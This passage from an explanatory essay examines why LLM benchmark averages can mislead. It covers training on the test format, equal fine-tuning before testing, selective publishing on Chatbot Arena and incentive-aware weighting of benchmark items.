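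Two rankings can have a correlation of 0.998 and still disagree about the top models. In a list of 100 models, completely reversing the order of the top ten and leaving the other 90 alone still gives 0.998. The two rankings also share every benchmark that nobody flagged, which pushes them towards agreement. If those benchmarks have undetected leaks, both rankings contain the same error. The correlation is good evidence that the flagged benchmarks weren't distorting the broad order, but it can't show that the top models are in the right order or that they would do as well on new work.

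### Practising the format

A model can also improve at a test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 base models, which developers had trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer data to this early training. To allow for differences in computing power C, they fitted

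accuracy = score from guessing + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, α is how fast they improve after it, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The newer models' advantage at equal computing power, θ, was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly.

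Changing the format had a similar effect. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer's text it assigns the highest probability, and the newer models had no advantage when scored this way. They had a large advantage when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. If these models had memorised MMLU's answers, some of that advantage would probably have survived the change of format. It seems to have come mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge.

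The case is weaker for mathematics, because working through 600,000 problems can teach a model both mathematics and the test format. Equal scores afterwards therefore don't show that the original gap came only from differences in familiarity with the format.

This can happen without developers intending it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by its effect on benchmark scores, using small training runs as described earlier. Choosing text this way will tend to favor text that resembles the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects such text deliberately. It scores a sample of documents by their closeness to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to score the rest of the corpus in the same way.

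Practice with a suite's question format makes the average a less reliable forecast, though it can still be useful. The practice helps a company whose staff will give the model multiple-choice questions, and it might help one whose work resembles the training examples in some other way. It probably doesn't help the shipping company.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the test to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers of later games didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly propose giving every model the same practice before testing, because nobody can reliably detect or prevent training for the test.

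Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 models. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which tends to be lower than the rank correlations quoted elsewhere.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal practice |
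|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two benchmarks, average (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open, a trivia test, with the others (τ) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement of text-prediction rankings with benchmark rankings (τ) | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

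A τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from uneven preparation. The common cause that the second premise requires looks stronger once preparation is equal.

To check whether fine-tuning itself had made the models alike, Zhang and colleagues ranked base models on how well they predicted new text before any fine-tuning. That ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ of 0.78), so the order reflects something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

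The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide makes agreement easier. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. The researchers left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as little improvement in many models, and this may have removed some of the awkward cases. Commercial developers often don't let outsiders fine-tune their models, so giving models equal practice can't correct most of the averages that buyers read.

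Another problem is finding suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question by trial and error. It then attempts each test question repeatedly, without seeing the correct answer, and is rewarded when an attempt matches its own most common answer. To check that this didn't merely fit the model to the test, they trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, with nearly identical results.

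They applied the method to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that other researchers had tuned to reason better. In published results, the tuned versions beat the original by about 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after equal practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its advantage, so equal practice does not remove every gain.

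The German company Aleph Alpha has a version that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten vectors (lists of numbers that act like extra words at the start of the prompt). This takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that ranks models after equal practice, compares choosing a model to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for an exam and a stronger one who didn't prepare. A company that will fine-tune the model on its own data should want the stronger model, even if it wasn't trained for the benchmark. If the company plans to use the model as released, the weaker model that was trained for the benchmark may do better, at least on work that resembles the benchmark.

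### Publishing the best result

Developers can raise a published average without further training by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model's lead over its rivals varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that runs twelve tests and reports the best six will show a lead nearly 4 points larger than the true one. An independent tester can remove this error by running all twelve.

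The bias from choosing the highest-scoring version of a model is harder to correct. If the versions are equally good and their scores have a standard error of σ, the highest score will be too high by about 1.5σ on average with 10 versions, 2.0σ with 27 and 2.2σ with 50.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a rating similar to Elo. Using data on about two million of these contests, they found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the one they preferred. In one three-month period, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

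The study estimates the benefit by simulation, but its two figures are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

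LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the identical copies' ratings agree within their margins of error. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks as new votes come in. It also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

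LMArena is right that the two ratings are statistically compatible, but a developer that publishes the higher one still gains from luck, so this doesn't answer the objection. The dispute is about the size of σ, the standard error. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of nearly 11, so the luckiest of 27 such copies would be rated about 21 points too high. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, which is reasonable for a model with several thousand votes. Selection can therefore decide the order of closely rated models soon after release. It matters less later, because doubling the number of votes with new ones roughly halves the error from selection. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

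*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that submitting near-copies also uses up votes, which makes every rating noisier. It proposes a ranking method that reduces the incentive to submit them.

Picking the version of a model with the highest rating makes that rating a less reliable forecast if the version came out ahead by luck, but not if it really is the best. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair, as long as the version Arena voters like best is also the best one for other work.

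Singh and colleagues have evidence that it may not be. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. They also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test designed to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and is judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. But LMArena didn't address the lack of improvement on other tasks, which is what matters for a forecast. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because LMArena runs the site and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

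### Building the skill itself

A company might make its model better at programming because programming benchmarks count in the index. This is not cheating. The gain is real, and a software firm will notice it, but the average can still become a worse forecast of how well the model does other work.

Suppose one developer raises its scores on the two coding benchmarks in a ten-benchmark suite by 20 points each, and another raises all ten scores by 4 points. Both averages rise by 4 points. If customs work depends on general ability and not on coding, the shipping company gains from the second developer's improvement but gains little or nothing from the first's. The company's forecast may have been accurate for years because earlier models improved on everything at once. It will be too high for a model that improved mainly on the abilities the suite tests, as models would in the "contingent"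 world, where each ability has to be developed separately.

This is the hardest of the four practices to correct, because there is no false score to remove. Giving every model the same practice won't even out differences in a skill that takes more than a little training to acquire. The average has to include tests of other abilities, or the buyer has to look at the separate scores.

### Private questions and tests that wear out

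Keeping the questions private prevents most contamination. It also helps testers detect contamination, since a model that scores 80 on public questions and 70 on private ones of equal difficulty has probably been trained on some of the public ones. But a tester who runs a private test through a developer's servers sends the developer the questions. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the Arena, where companies that serve their own models can collect every prompt sent to those models. Privacy also doesn't stop developers from practising the format or concentrating on the skills the test is known to cover.

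A broad suite is harder to manipulate than a single test, and the method of combining scores matters too. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the median number of tasks, across all models, that a developer would have to train on to take first place overall. It assumes that training on a task moves the model to first place on that task and changes nothing else.

| Suite | Tasks needed, arithmetic mean | Tasks needed, mean win rate |
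|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 22 models | 16 of 57 (28%) | 44.5 of 57 (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models | 13 of 24 (54%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

With an arithmetic mean, a perfect score on one task can make up for weak scores on others, but with mean win rate, a model that already beats 90% of its rivals on a task can gain at most 10 points there, however high its new score. Under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is provably hard to compute in the worst case, though good approximations exist.

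These medians include many weak models, and a model already near the top would need fewer tasks. Training on some MMLU subjects would probably also help with the rest, since all 57 use the same format. The developers with the most to gain would therefore probably need fewer tasks than the medians indicate.

Benchmarks can become saturated even without manipulation. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Saturated benchmarks have almost no effective weight among the leading models, so a developer can concentrate on the others.

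Replacing a saturated test makes old practice less useful. But it interrupts the record of scores, as the revisions of the Artificial Analysis index did, and it can be expensive, as Wan and colleagues' estimate for GDPval suggests. Zhang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks come with training questions so that testers can give every model equal practice. Those questions make each benchmark more expensive, but a suite may need fewer benchmarks if their rankings agree.

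### Choosing weights with the developer in mind

If developers work on whatever an index rewards, its weights affect which abilities they improve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights would do the most good. It adapts a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom devised for paying employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

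A designer publishes weights for the items in a benchmark, and a developer then decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and learning by trial and error. The model uses these symbols:

- v is the list of weights, one per item. The published score is vᵀy, the weighted sum of the results y.
- a is the developer's effort on each activity.
- A says how much each activity improves each item, so that y = Aa + ε.
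- ε is noise, such as the luck of a training run, and Σ records its size and how far it is shared between items.
- C sets the cost of effort, ½aᵀCa, which rises faster as effort increases.
- r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk.
- w is how much society values a better result on each item.

The developer chooses effort to maximise its expected score, minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk:

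vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

The risk penalty doesn't depend on effort, so setting the derivative of the remaining terms to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca. The best effort is therefore a = C⁻¹Aᵀv, and the expected results are Aa = AC⁻¹Aᵀv. Haupt and colleagues write M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ and call it improvability. Its diagonal entries are large for items that are easy to improve, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much the same effort improves two items at once. In this notation, the expected results are Mv and the cost of effort is ½vᵀMv.

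The designer wants the value of the results to society, minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk, to be as large as possible:

W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Mw = (M + rΣ)v, and so

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

With a single item, M is a number x and Σ a number s, and the formula becomes v* = xw/(x + rs). Let w = 1. An item that is easy to improve and fairly precise, with x = 4 and rs = 1, has a best weight of 4/5 = 0.8. An item that is hard to improve and noisy, with x = 1 and rs = 4, has a best weight of 1/5 = 0.2. Society values the two items equally, but rewarding the noisy one heavily makes the developer bear a lot of risk for little improvement. For the noisy item, W is −1.5 at a weight of 1, which is worse than leaving the item out, and 0.1 at a weight of 0.2.

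The formula also shows when a proxy should get weight. Suppose a second item, the proxy, has no value in itself (w = 0) but is less noisy, with rs = 1, and the same effort improves both items equally, so every entry of M is 1. The best weights are then about 0.11 for the valuable item and 0.44 for the proxy. The designer does better by rewarding mainly the proxy, because effort on it also improves the valuable item. If developers find a separate way to raise the proxy, such as memorising its answers, the off-diagonal entries of M fall to zero, and so does the proxy's best weight.

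These weights are meant to give good incentives, but they don't necessarily produce the best forecast. A buyer might learn something about a model from a saturated or very expensive item, even if that item is a poor target for a developer.

Haupt and colleagues then examined the items in OLMES for value, improvability and noise. They estimated improvability from 4-billion-parameter models given different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on examples was the most efficient way to raise performance for 50% of items, trial-and-error learning for 35% and pretraining for 14%. The items best suited to pretraining take about 29 times as many resources to improve as those best suited to fine-tuning. An equally weighted average therefore encourages developers to fine-tune, which is also how they give a model practice at a test's format. The estimates for single items are very uncertain.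 For example, one HellaSwag item ranked 1,489th for ease of improvement, with an interval from 194th to 13,373rd.

Across eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed, HellaSwag items had about three times the noise of MMLU items, even after allowing for difficulty. Both sets of models are far smaller than commercial ones, whose noise and costs could follow a different pattern.

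The researchers measured value with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over and where they want to stay involved. A language model matched each OLMES item to the five work activities it most resembled. Only 6% of the matching weight went to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper, and over a quarter went to activities where they wanted little or no AI. For each of the 52 mathematics items in a sample of 317, some general-knowledge item was better on both counts.

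That is a weak reason to drop mathematics from a suite. The survey asked what workers want AI to do, which leaves out customers, employers, students, scientists and anyone affected by an unsafe model, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge. People who drive over a bridge need the engineer's calculations to be right, even if engineers don't want to delegate them. The matching also gives an item credit for resembling an activity, without evidence that models get better at the activity as they improve on the item. For example, a trivia question can count towards "making decisions" even if answering it doesn't help anyone make a decision.

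Haupt and colleagues present their results as a way to find items that are weak on all three measures. They don't calculate final weights for OLMES, which would require choosing a value for r and deciding whose welfare counts.
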